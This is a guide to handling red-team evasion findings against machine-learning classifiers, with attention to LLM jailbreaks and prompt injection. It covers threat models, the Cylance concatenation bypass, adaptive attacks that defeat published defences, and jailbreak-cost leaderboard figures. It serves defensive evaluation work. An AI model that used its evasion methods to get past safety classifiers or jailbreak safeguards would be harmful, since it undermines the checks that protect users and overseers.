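# How to fix adversarial evasion findings: retraining, ensembles, detection layers and documented risk acceptance

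## What is an evasion finding, and what are the options for dealing with one?

Many security decisions now rest on machine-learning models, which learn from examples how to sort their inputs. Mail providers use them to spot malicious attachments, banks to spot fraudulent payments, and makers of language models to spot requests that the model should refuse. In an evasion attack, someone gives a trained model an input built to make it decide wrongly. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Tampering with the model's training data is a different attack, called poisoning. A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. An evasion finding is a red team's documented demonstration that a class of adversarial examples works against a given system.

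Evasion also happens outside laboratories. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. They also describe how researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these without any mathematics, by cropping, masking and blurring images.

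### From input to score to decision

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Software first turns the input into a list of numbers called features. For an attachment, these might be the number of embedded scripts, the length of the text and the age of the file format. The model combines the features into one score and compares it with a threshold to make a decision. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017; first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write the features as x and the score as g(x). If g(x) is below zero, the classifier treats the input as legitimate; otherwise it treats it as malicious. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly zero.

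A toy filter with two features shows how an attacker crosses that boundary. Suppose that

g = 1.5 × (embedded scripts) − 0.1 × (pages of text) − 0.4

because, in the files from which the filter learned, scripts usually meant trouble and long documents were usually harmless. A malicious document with one script and two pages scores 0.9, and the filter blocks it. The attacker now adds twelve pages of ordinary prose. The score drops to −0.3 and the filter lets the document through, with the script in it working exactly as before. The page count was a decent clue to harmlessness among ordinary files, but it has no bearing on what the script does, and the attacker can change it for nothing. Real filters use far more features and their boundaries bend in complicated ways. The gap between what the score depends on and what the file does remains.

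How far past the boundary the attacker goes also matters. Biggio and colleagues point out that a small shift of the threshold catches an input that only just crosses it, so a sensible attacker pushes the score as low as possible. In the toy filter, a document with one script and thirty pages scores −1.9. To catch it by moving the threshold alone, the owner would have to block everything that scores −1.9 or more, including every script-free document of fifteen pages or fewer.

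### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An attacker can alter an input only within limits. Biggio and colleagues state the attacker's problem as an optimisation: starting from a malicious input x₀, find the x that minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max. The function d measures how much the attacker has altered the input, and d_max is the most the attacker can alter it. What d should measure depends on the application. A spammer can replace only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement. Removing content from a malicious PDF file is not feasible, so the attacker adds content, and each addition may change several features at once. For images, the usual limit is that a person should still recognise the picture. Programs and network traffic have to keep working, and Vassilev and colleagues note that methods developed for images often produce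 infeasible inputs there.

A success rate measured at one limit is therefore a single point on a curve. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) recommends repeating the test with larger and larger limits to see how gradually the classifier's performance declines. A filter that fails only after the attacker has rewritten most of a file is much more robust than one that fails after a single edit, even if attacks on both eventually reach the same success rate.

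Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the features but not the trained model. Some black-box attackers see only the model's final decision. Others see its score, which is more useful because it shows whether a change has moved the input closer to the decision boundary. Even with such limited access, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build the attack against it, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack made for one model to work on another.

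Evasion is easier when the attacker knows more about the system. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, orders five scenarios by the attacker's knowledge and explains that a better estimate of the classifier lets the attacker succeed with fewer changes to the file. Published results can depend heavily on generous assumptions about this knowledge. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues re-examined an attack on a hospital system that looks for suspicious access to patient records. The attacker, a member of staff, wants to open one particular record unnoticed and makes other requests as cover. With the complete access log, the attack succeeded for 77% of the target requests and 100% of the covering ones. With partial knowledge of the log, the figures were 70% and 25%. Even the partial-knowledge test was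 generous to the attacker, since Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working seven days a week would observe about 140 requests, out of an average of 82,498 in the log.

White-box tests are still useful because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, they are meant to measure a system against the worst case. But a white-box result is weak evidence about what an outsider could do soon, so the system's owner needs to know whether the red team measured the worst case or what an outsider could do.

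### Two rates and a mail provider

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under stated conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no clear meaning until the tester has fixed what counts as success, which range of attack goals the attempts represent, and what the attacker may know and do. The rate also depends on whether the tester counts single attempts or series of attempts. If a single attempt works 5% of the time, an attacker who may make 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Two testers could therefore correctly report 5% and 92% for the same weakness.

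A person or automated judge also has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this judge is often a highly imperfect stand-in for the criterion people care about. They study language models, where it can be hard to tell whether an answer was really harmful. The problem also arises with malware, where a red team that counts delivered files without checking that they still run will overstate its success.

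The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the system wrongly blocks or flags. Almost any fix for evasion can raise it, and the effect is easy to underestimate because harmless inputs usually far outnumber attacks.

A hypothetical mail provider scans 1,000,000 attachments a day. Of these, 1,000 are malicious, including 50 that attackers have altered to evade the filter. For simplicity, we assume the filter catches the other 950. A red team shows that 60% of altered files pass, so 30 malicious files get through each day, or about 11,000 a year.

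The provider's ordinary statistics would barely show this, since the filter still catches 970 of every 1,000 malicious files. If a fix raises the false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the provider blocks another 999 of its 999,000 harmless attachments every day to stop at most 30 malicious ones. That may still be worth it, because one opened malicious attachment can be very expensive, but it is not obvious.

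The figure of 30 is less certain than it looks. The red team measured its 60% on files it built itself, while the 50 altered files in the daily mail come from strangers who may be less or more skilled. The provider cannot count those 50 directly, because a file that evades the filter raises no alarm. The number of altered files could also grow from 50 to 500 a day if a working method spreads.

### The same problem in language models

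NIST's taxonomy divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. It uses "evasion" only for attacks on predictive systems and lists related attacks on generative systems under other names. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that makes a language model's safeguards fail. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. The vocabulary has not settled. NIST's own summary page lists evasion under both kinds of system, and NIST plans to update the taxonomy annually.

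There is a technical reason to keep the names separate. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so text meant as data can act as a command, whereas a malware classifier has no instructions to override. Whoever has to repair the system is still in much the same situation in both cases. They have a demonstration that certain inputs work, a practically unlimited supply of variants that might also work, and a model that performs well on normal traffic and that nobody wants to ruin.

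In the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also describe similar remedies for both kinds of system, including training on attacks and detecting them. Randomized smoothing, which takes a classifier's most likely answer under random noise, has a counterpart for language models that combines the answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt. For language models, they also advise designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output once malicious people have access to it.

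### What a usable finding states

A finding that consists of "The filter can be bypassed" and one attached file is true but poor, because the owner can do little except block that file. A usable finding covers five things.

An evasion finding records what the red team knew, what it could query, and how it got that knowledge or access. Eykholt and colleagues also suggest asking whether the attacker's access already points to a larger failure, such as weak passwords or missing monitoring, that ordinary security measures can fix. For example, if the attack started from a stolen copy of the model, the finding is partly about theft.

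An evasion finding describes a class of inputs, and the reported file is only one sample from it. The class may be narrow, or as wide as the one behind the universal bypass that researchers found for the malware detector made by the security firm Cylance.

An evasion finding includes the success rate, the limit on changes, the number of attempts allowed and the size of the test. Six files out of ten and 600 out of 1,000 both give a rate of 60%, but with ten files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

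An evasion finding includes an estimate of the effort required in hours, queries, money and skill. It also describes what happens after the wrong decision, which is the basis for any severity rating.

The mail provider's finding might be that an outsider can get a working malicious document past the filter in 60% of cases by adding ordinary text and formatting to it. The outsider knows nothing about the model but can send files to their own account and see which ones arrive. The red team tried 1,000 altered files once each and checked that all of them still ran. Each took less than an hour to prepare. If a recipient opens one, the attacker can run programs on that person's computer.

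### The options

An owner who has such a finding can do six things, alone or in combination:

- Block the reported input, or anything that matches a rule written from it.
- Retrain the model on attacks like the reported ones, with the right answers attached.
- Replace the single model with an ensemble, several models whose outputs the system combines into one decision.
- Add a detection layer, a separate component that flags or blocks suspected attacks before or after the main model acts.
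- Change the system around the model so that a wrong decision does less harm, for example by opening every attachment in an isolated environment first.
- Accept the risk, by having someone with the authority to do so record a decision to operate with the weakness that remains.

None of the technical options is a complete fix. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. People adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. The defences against evasion that have held up best reduce accuracy, take more computing time, or both, and designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate "remains an open problem". A theoretical result implies a similar limit for language models. As long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some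 prompt exists that will trigger it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack.

Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation about how much risk is tolerable, because the answer depends on the application. They also deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given the known attacks and imperfect defences. The system's owner has to make that decision. Whatever mixture of fixes the mail provider chooses, some altered files will probably still get through, and someone there will have to decide how many are acceptable.

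## Why does blocking the reported input rarely fix the weakness?

The mail provider could block the red team's document within minutes by adding its digital fingerprint to a list of files the filter always rejects. An attacker could then change one character, which changes the fingerprint, and the document would get through again. A broader rule, such as rejecting any document that contains the same added prose, would last longer. How much longer depends on how many other inputs cause the same wrong decision, and for most learned models there are a great many.

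### Many small changes add up

The simplest explanation for this abundance comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, as the toy filter did with scripts and pages. Suppose the attacker may change every feature by at most e. The most effective attack pushes each feature by the full e in whichever direction helps, and the score then shifts by

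e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights and the bars mean that minus signs drop out. The limit on each single change stays the same however many features the model has, but every extra feature makes the sum longer.

If a filter has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05, and e is 0.1, then each feature contributes a shift of 0.005 and all 1,000 together contribute 5. If a shift of 4 crosses the decision boundary, changing any 800 of the features is enough. There are about 6.6 × 10²¹⁵ ways to choose those 800, so nobody could list every substitute for one blocked input.

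Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the shifts cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.16. An accidental shift of 4 would be 25 times the typical size. The filter can handle natural variation very well and still fail against someone who chooses the direction of every change.

The same arithmetic applies to broader restrictions. If the owner makes 100 of the 1,000 features impossible to manipulate, the attacker still has 900, which can produce a shift of 4.5. The attack fails only if the owner takes away more than 200 features, and the filter presumably used those features because they helped it sort ordinary files.

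Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, the error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are not linear overall, but their designers build them largely from linear parts to make them easier to train. An attack that treated one small network as linear made it misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. As they moved an image further in the direction of the attack, the network misclassified it over a wide range, and a blocklist entry removes only one point in that range. The researchers concluded that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point where it ends, and that the same change often works on many different inputs.

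Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute this argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that adding features increases the attacker's shift and the ordinary score in the same proportion. When they enlarged the digit images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, giving more than 50 times as many features, the changes needed to fool the model were just as visible as before. They also constructed two classes of image for which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and by then a person could not name the class either. So the shift of 4 in the example is an assumption about one filter, and having 1,000 features does not by itself make a filter easy to fool.

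Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part but tilt so that it lies very close to the data in directions where ordinary inputs hardly vary. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) adds evidence against the linear explanation, which assumes that the change from an image to its adversarial version stays within one linear piece of the network. The paper measured this change and found that it crosses many pieces.

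The linear argument therefore explains less than Goodfellow and colleagues claimed. The dispute makes little difference for a blocklist. If a tilted boundary runs close to the data, an attacker can still cross it in many places, and blocking one crossing does not move the boundary.

### Clues that are useful but easy to fake

A second explanation concerns the features the model has learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is clearly above zero, meaning that the feature tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature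 that fails this second test, such as the page count in the toy filter, is non-robust.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training photograph very slightly until an ordinary model misclassified it, then relabelled it with the model's wrong answer. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. They trained a fresh model on this set alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs, where guessing would have scored 10%.

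| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, same wrong class for every member of a class | 43.7% |

The 43.7% is the strongest evidence among these figures because everything a person would recognise in that training set pointed to the wrong class. The model can only have learned to classify real photographs by using patterns that people do not notice. In the random version, a small part of the accuracy may come from traces of robust features in the training images.

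On this account, ordinary training rewards the model for using the same non-robust features that let a red team fool it, because they reduce errors on ordinary data just as robust features do. A blocklist doesn't change the model's reliance on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the vulnerability will persist until training explicitly discourages models from using them. When they removed most non-robust features from a training set, ordinary training on it produced a considerably more robust model. Their account also suggests that attacks transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn similar features.

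Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some examples that do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and propose superposition as another candidate. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small models, Gorton and Lewis could change robustness by changing superposition, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a larger image network, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition.

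The accounts may be compatible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links superposition to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. In its explanation, training on attacks makes a network abandon non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to represent and less superposition. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. An owner does not have to wait for the answer, because each account puts the cause in what the model has learned, which a rule about one input does not change.

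### How many independent ways around?

The figure of 10²¹⁵ overstates the attacker's freedom in one respect. Any two of those attacks share at least 600 changed features, so a rule aimed at the shared pattern might catch nearly all of them. The owner would want to know how many attacks exist that share no changed features with each other.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured this by counting attack directions at right angles to one another, so that none is a blend of the others. If an attack needs only a fraction α of the largest effect the permitted change could have, there are roughly 1/α² such directions, up to the number of features. An attacker who needs a fifth of the maximum has 25. In the 1,000-feature example the attacker needs four-fifths, so by this measure all the variants amount to a single direction. Moving the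 boundary further from ordinary inputs therefore removes far more attacks than any list of blocked inputs could.

An attacker can change the same image in many independent directions that fool a model. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 such directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the network 99% of the time. A different type of network had about 15 directions per image.

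Tramèr and colleagues' results on Android malware are closer to the mail provider's problem. Each app had 1,000 yes-or-no features, and an attack could flip at most ten. At least one attack worked for 89% of the inputs. On average, they found 42 successful attacks per input, no two of which changed the same feature, so an owner who completely blocked one would still face 41 others. Flipping ten features at random did not raise the error rate. They did not check that the altered apps would still work as intended, so some of the 42 attacks may be impossible in a real program.

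The space of possible attacks is sometimes smaller. *PubDef* (2023) considers attackers who can only build their attacks on publicly available models and rely on them transferring to the target. If such attacks cluster in a few dimensions, training on a few of them would cover the rest. The evidence for this clustering is limited. For three randomly chosen photographs, attacks built on one group of models, those already trained for robustness, showed some signs of it. Still, a defence built from a handful of examples has a better chance of working when the owner can be confident that attackers have few options.

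### The Cylance bypass

The best-documented dispute over such a fix concerns CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance. In 2019 its main component was a neural network that used 7,000 features to score each program from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). A separate list of exceptions could override the network's score for certain families of programs.

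Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber studied the product and suspected that the exceptions pointed to a bias in the network itself. They added text from a harmless program on the list to the end of malicious files. Like the extra pages in the toy example, the text had no effect on what the files did. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*, the score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to +999. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said that the analysis, bypass and write-up had taken about a week.

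Skylight Cyber's researchers published *Cylance, I Kill You!* on 18 July 2019 without first warning the company, because they did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. They reported that it worked on all ten leading malware families of May 2019 and, when they added the text more than once, on up to 88.54% (340) of a larger set of 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%" for the same number of files, possibly from an earlier stage of the same test.

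CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, published its own assessment, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), on 1 August. It gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50%. The two rates are hard to compare because the assessment does not describe the files in Cylance's tests or the criterion for success. CERT/CC judged the attacker's effort to be low either way.

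BlackBerry Cylance (2019) also disputed the word "universal", describing the finding as a way to bypass one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". The product had other defences, such as controls on scripts and memory. However, Skylight's researchers had run altered files on machines with Cylance installed, and reported that nothing else had stopped the files.

On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry Cylance announced a fix in three parts:

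- The component that extracts features from a file now included controls to detect manipulation and keep it from affecting the score.
- The company strengthened the model so that it would notice when certain features carried disproportionate weight.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

It had already fixed the scoring that ran on its own servers, and promised an update for customers' computers within days. The fix did considerably more than a blocklist would. In terms of the linear argument, the second measure limits how far a group of features can shift the score, and the third reduces the number of features the attacker can use.

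Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take longer. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly produce a blacklist-based hotfix, but that attackers would easily defeat it. To remove the bias itself, he thought Cylance would probably have to change how it selected features, make the model much less dependent on text, retrain it and validate it rigorously. He also suggested making the product harder to analyse, and either removing the lists of exceptions or giving them less weight. He did not answer SearchSecurity's questions about Cylance's announced fix, so these remarks are not his assessment of it.

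CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find, but it wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from neural networks similar in structure to the Cylance model, which researchers had already fooled in face recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts an attacker more than the structure of images does. It advised customers to apply the patch and add layers of protection. A US government alert the next day, CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), referred administrators to the same advice.

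The later evidence is mixed. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the enterprise edition was safe, but they could not check this. The same month, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, an independent testing firm, had tried Skylight's techniques and some others on the latest version of CylancePROTECT, and that the product detected every variation. The company had requested the test, and its announcement does not give the number of variations. The result is reasonable evidence that the enterprise fix covered more than the original text, but it cannot rule out CERT/CC's prediction, which was about bypasses that nobody had yet built.

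### A weakness in the method

In March 2020 CERT/CC published another note, VU#425163, on a general weakness in neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The note lists no affected vendors. CERT/CC calls the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and states that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it. In the known cases, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. CERT/CC gives examples from speech recognition, face recognition and driver assistance but no proof, so "always" is best read as a warning about how these models behave in practice.

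This entry was unusual for a vulnerability database because the usual remedy is a patch, and CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training and testing the model on adversarial examples, combined with other defences around the model. It described adversarial training as the only well-tested defence, which makes attacks significantly harder but doesn't guarantee safety. It warned that altering inputs before they reach the model and hiding the information attackers use to search for a weak direction both fail once the attacker knows of them.

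The Cylance fix and VU#425163 suggest that an owner should word the ticket for an evasion finding to describe the weakness, such as "The score depends too much on text that anyone can add." "Reject files containing this text" belongs in a separate ticket, which someone can finish in an afternoon. The ticket for the weakness should stay open after that one closes.

### When a point fix is still right

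A rule that blocks the reported input is often the right first step. A team can deploy it quickly, without retraining and validating a model. It also stops people who copy a published attack without understanding it. CERT/CC stressed that unsophisticated attackers could use the Cylance bypass on any program they had by adding text to it. Such attackers may not be able to find replacement text when the original stops working.

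Suppose someone publishes the red team's method and the number of altered files the mail provider receives rises from 50 to 500 a day. If the 450 new files are straight copies and 60% of them get past the filter, the provider delivers an extra 270 malicious files a day. A rule that recognises the copied text would stop all 270, but not the 30 a day that were already getting through from people who write their own text.

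The mail provider still needs to test the rule on harmless traffic. In the Cylance case, the added text came from a legitimate program, so a rule that rejected every file containing it would have blocked that program too. If a rule wrongly matches one harmless attachment in 100,000, the provider loses about ten legitimate attachments a day, which is probably acceptable while the copies are circulating but not a year later. The provider should therefore set a date for reviewing the rule and record how often it matches. If the count falls, the copyists may have given up or changed the text.

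A point fix also protects users during the slower work on the model, which matters most once the details of an attack are public. Skylight withheld the exact text in July and published it on 7 September, when, by its own account, the home edition was still vulnerable to the bypass. Anyone could then copy the attack, and even a crude rule against that text would have protected home users from the people who did.

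## How can one tell whether a fix has worked?

Suppose the mail provider has changed its filter, and the red team resends the 600 altered files that got through the first time. The new filter blocks every one. This is a static test, which replays attacks made before the fix. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the fix and builds new attacks against it. Even if a fix blocks every attack in a static test, an attacker may need almost no extra work to evade it.

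The toy filter shows how this happens. It gave a malicious document with one script and fourteen pages a score of −0.3 and let it through. Suppose the owner retrains the filter, and the weight on each page drops from 0.1 to 0.07. The same document now scores 0.12, so the filter blocks it, and a static test made of such documents gives an attack success rate of zero. But if the attacker adds two more pages of prose, the document scores −0.02 and gets through again.

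The stored files were only as extreme as the old filter required, so even a small shift of the decision boundary stops some of them, whether or not it addresses the weakness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and consider a test against such attacks "of very limited utility". A similar problem arises with jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, adapted most of the published jailbreaks they assembled for testing, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of the popular ones. They found that the underlying trick often still works with new wording.

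For adaptive tests, Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule of security. The owner may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The secret could be a random number drawn afresh for each file, but not a fixed list of suspicious phrases, which an attacker can discover by trial and error.

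Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an adaptive attack comes after the designers have completely specified the defence, so any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive test.

### How a defence can hide a weakness

Most white-box attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which shows for each feature how the score would change if that feature changed slightly. The attack takes a small step in the most helpful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the attack fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

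Suppose the original toy filter rounds the page count down to a multiple of ten. A document with one script and two pages now scores 1.1. Adding one or two pages doesn't change the score, so a search that tries one page at a time finds no improvement and stops. But at twenty pages the document scores −0.9 and gets through.

Athalye and colleagues looked for this effect in nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine papers claimed some resistance to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences turned out to rely on obscured gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven were:

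| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Converting each colour value to a row of ones and zeros ("thermometer encoding"), plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image closer to typical training images | 46% | 9% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar changes | over 60% | 0% |

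The new attacks were fairly simple. When a defence contained abrupt steps, the researchers calculated the gradient as if those steps were a smooth function. When it used randomness, they averaged over many random draws. The resizing defence's designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible".

The designers of thermometer encoding had a clue in their own results. Adversarial examples built on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs:

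- An attack that takes a single step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack still fails on some inputs when it may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

None of these five signs should appear if the search works properly, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it does. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had started to treat the signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of hidden gradients do not fit them.

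Carlini and colleagues recommend testing the attack as well as the defence. The red team should check that its attack beats the same model with the defence removed, and that any new attack method beats models already known to be weak. If the defence uses randomness, the attack should succeed once the tester holds the random choices constant. Doubling the number of attack steps should not raise the success rate, because a rise means the search stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues also warn that some useless defences would pass every check on their list.

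By 2020 nearly all new defences were published with some adaptive testing, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. The designers had often reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. But each required someone to study the particular defence and work out which parts mattered, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this work cannot be automated.

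Of the 22 defences in the two studies, only two kept the robustness their designers had claimed. This isn't a failure rate for all fixes, because the 2020 study chose defences to illustrate different ideas, most of the 22 were for image classifiers, and the attackers had full access. A defence that fails under those conditions might still slow down a stranger who can only send files to a mail provider. But the designers were experts who had mostly tried to break their own work, so an owner should put little weight on a fix that only its builder has attacked. Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-evaluated 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass them.

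### What a clean retest proves

Suppose the red team makes 300 new altered files with its original method, and the repaired filter blocks them all. If each file had a probability p of getting through, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the method's success rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/n when none of n trials succeeds.

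For the mail provider, a rate of 1% would mean about 180 delivered files a year, compared with 11,000 before the fix. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. Small tests prove very little. A sample report in *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, includes a warning that one category had only 25 runs instead of the suggested 100. If no attack succeeded, 25 runs would show only that the rate is below about 11%, and 100 runs that it is below about 3%.

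The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the red team made its 300 files by pasting each of ten pieces of text into thirty documents, and the filter reacts only to the pasted text, then the team has run only ten trials and the bound is 26%.

It also assumes that the tester recognises every success. Timm and colleagues found that the automated graders they used for language-model answers missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. If graders miss that share, 300 attempts graded as failures would give a bound of about 1.3% instead of 1%.

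Above all, the bound applies only to attacks from the same source as the trials. It does not cover an attacker who invents a different method, and testing 300,000 more files made by the old method would not change that. Carlini and colleagues explain that a few hundred random samples can measure average performance but not the worst case. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly.

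### The cost of finding a way around

No finite test can show that every attack fails, but a tester can estimate how much an attacker would have to spend before one succeeds. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, used this measure for the leaderboard it launched in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tested 1,500 combinations on four leading language models, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests they used covered five domains: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosives. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

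| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The figures of $58 and $278 are the amount spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI also made a more detailed estimate for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. It multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per candidate and the number of candidates the attacker tries before one works. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and, if at least half succeed, tests it on about a hundred. In this estimate, ten variants of one trick count for less than ten different tricks.

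When a search finds nothing, there is no average to calculate, so FAR.AI used the rule of three. It assumed that a search of that size would find about three universal jailbreaks on average, the highest average at which there is still a 5% chance of finding none. The resulting $14,200 is a lower bound. A longer unsuccessful search would have raised it, so the figure partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched.

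The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. For cyberattack requests to Gemini, the detailed estimate is $581 with the cheap first screen and $6,200 without it. For the same kind of request to Grok, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, while the detailed estimate is $206. The models ranked in the same order in every variation Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

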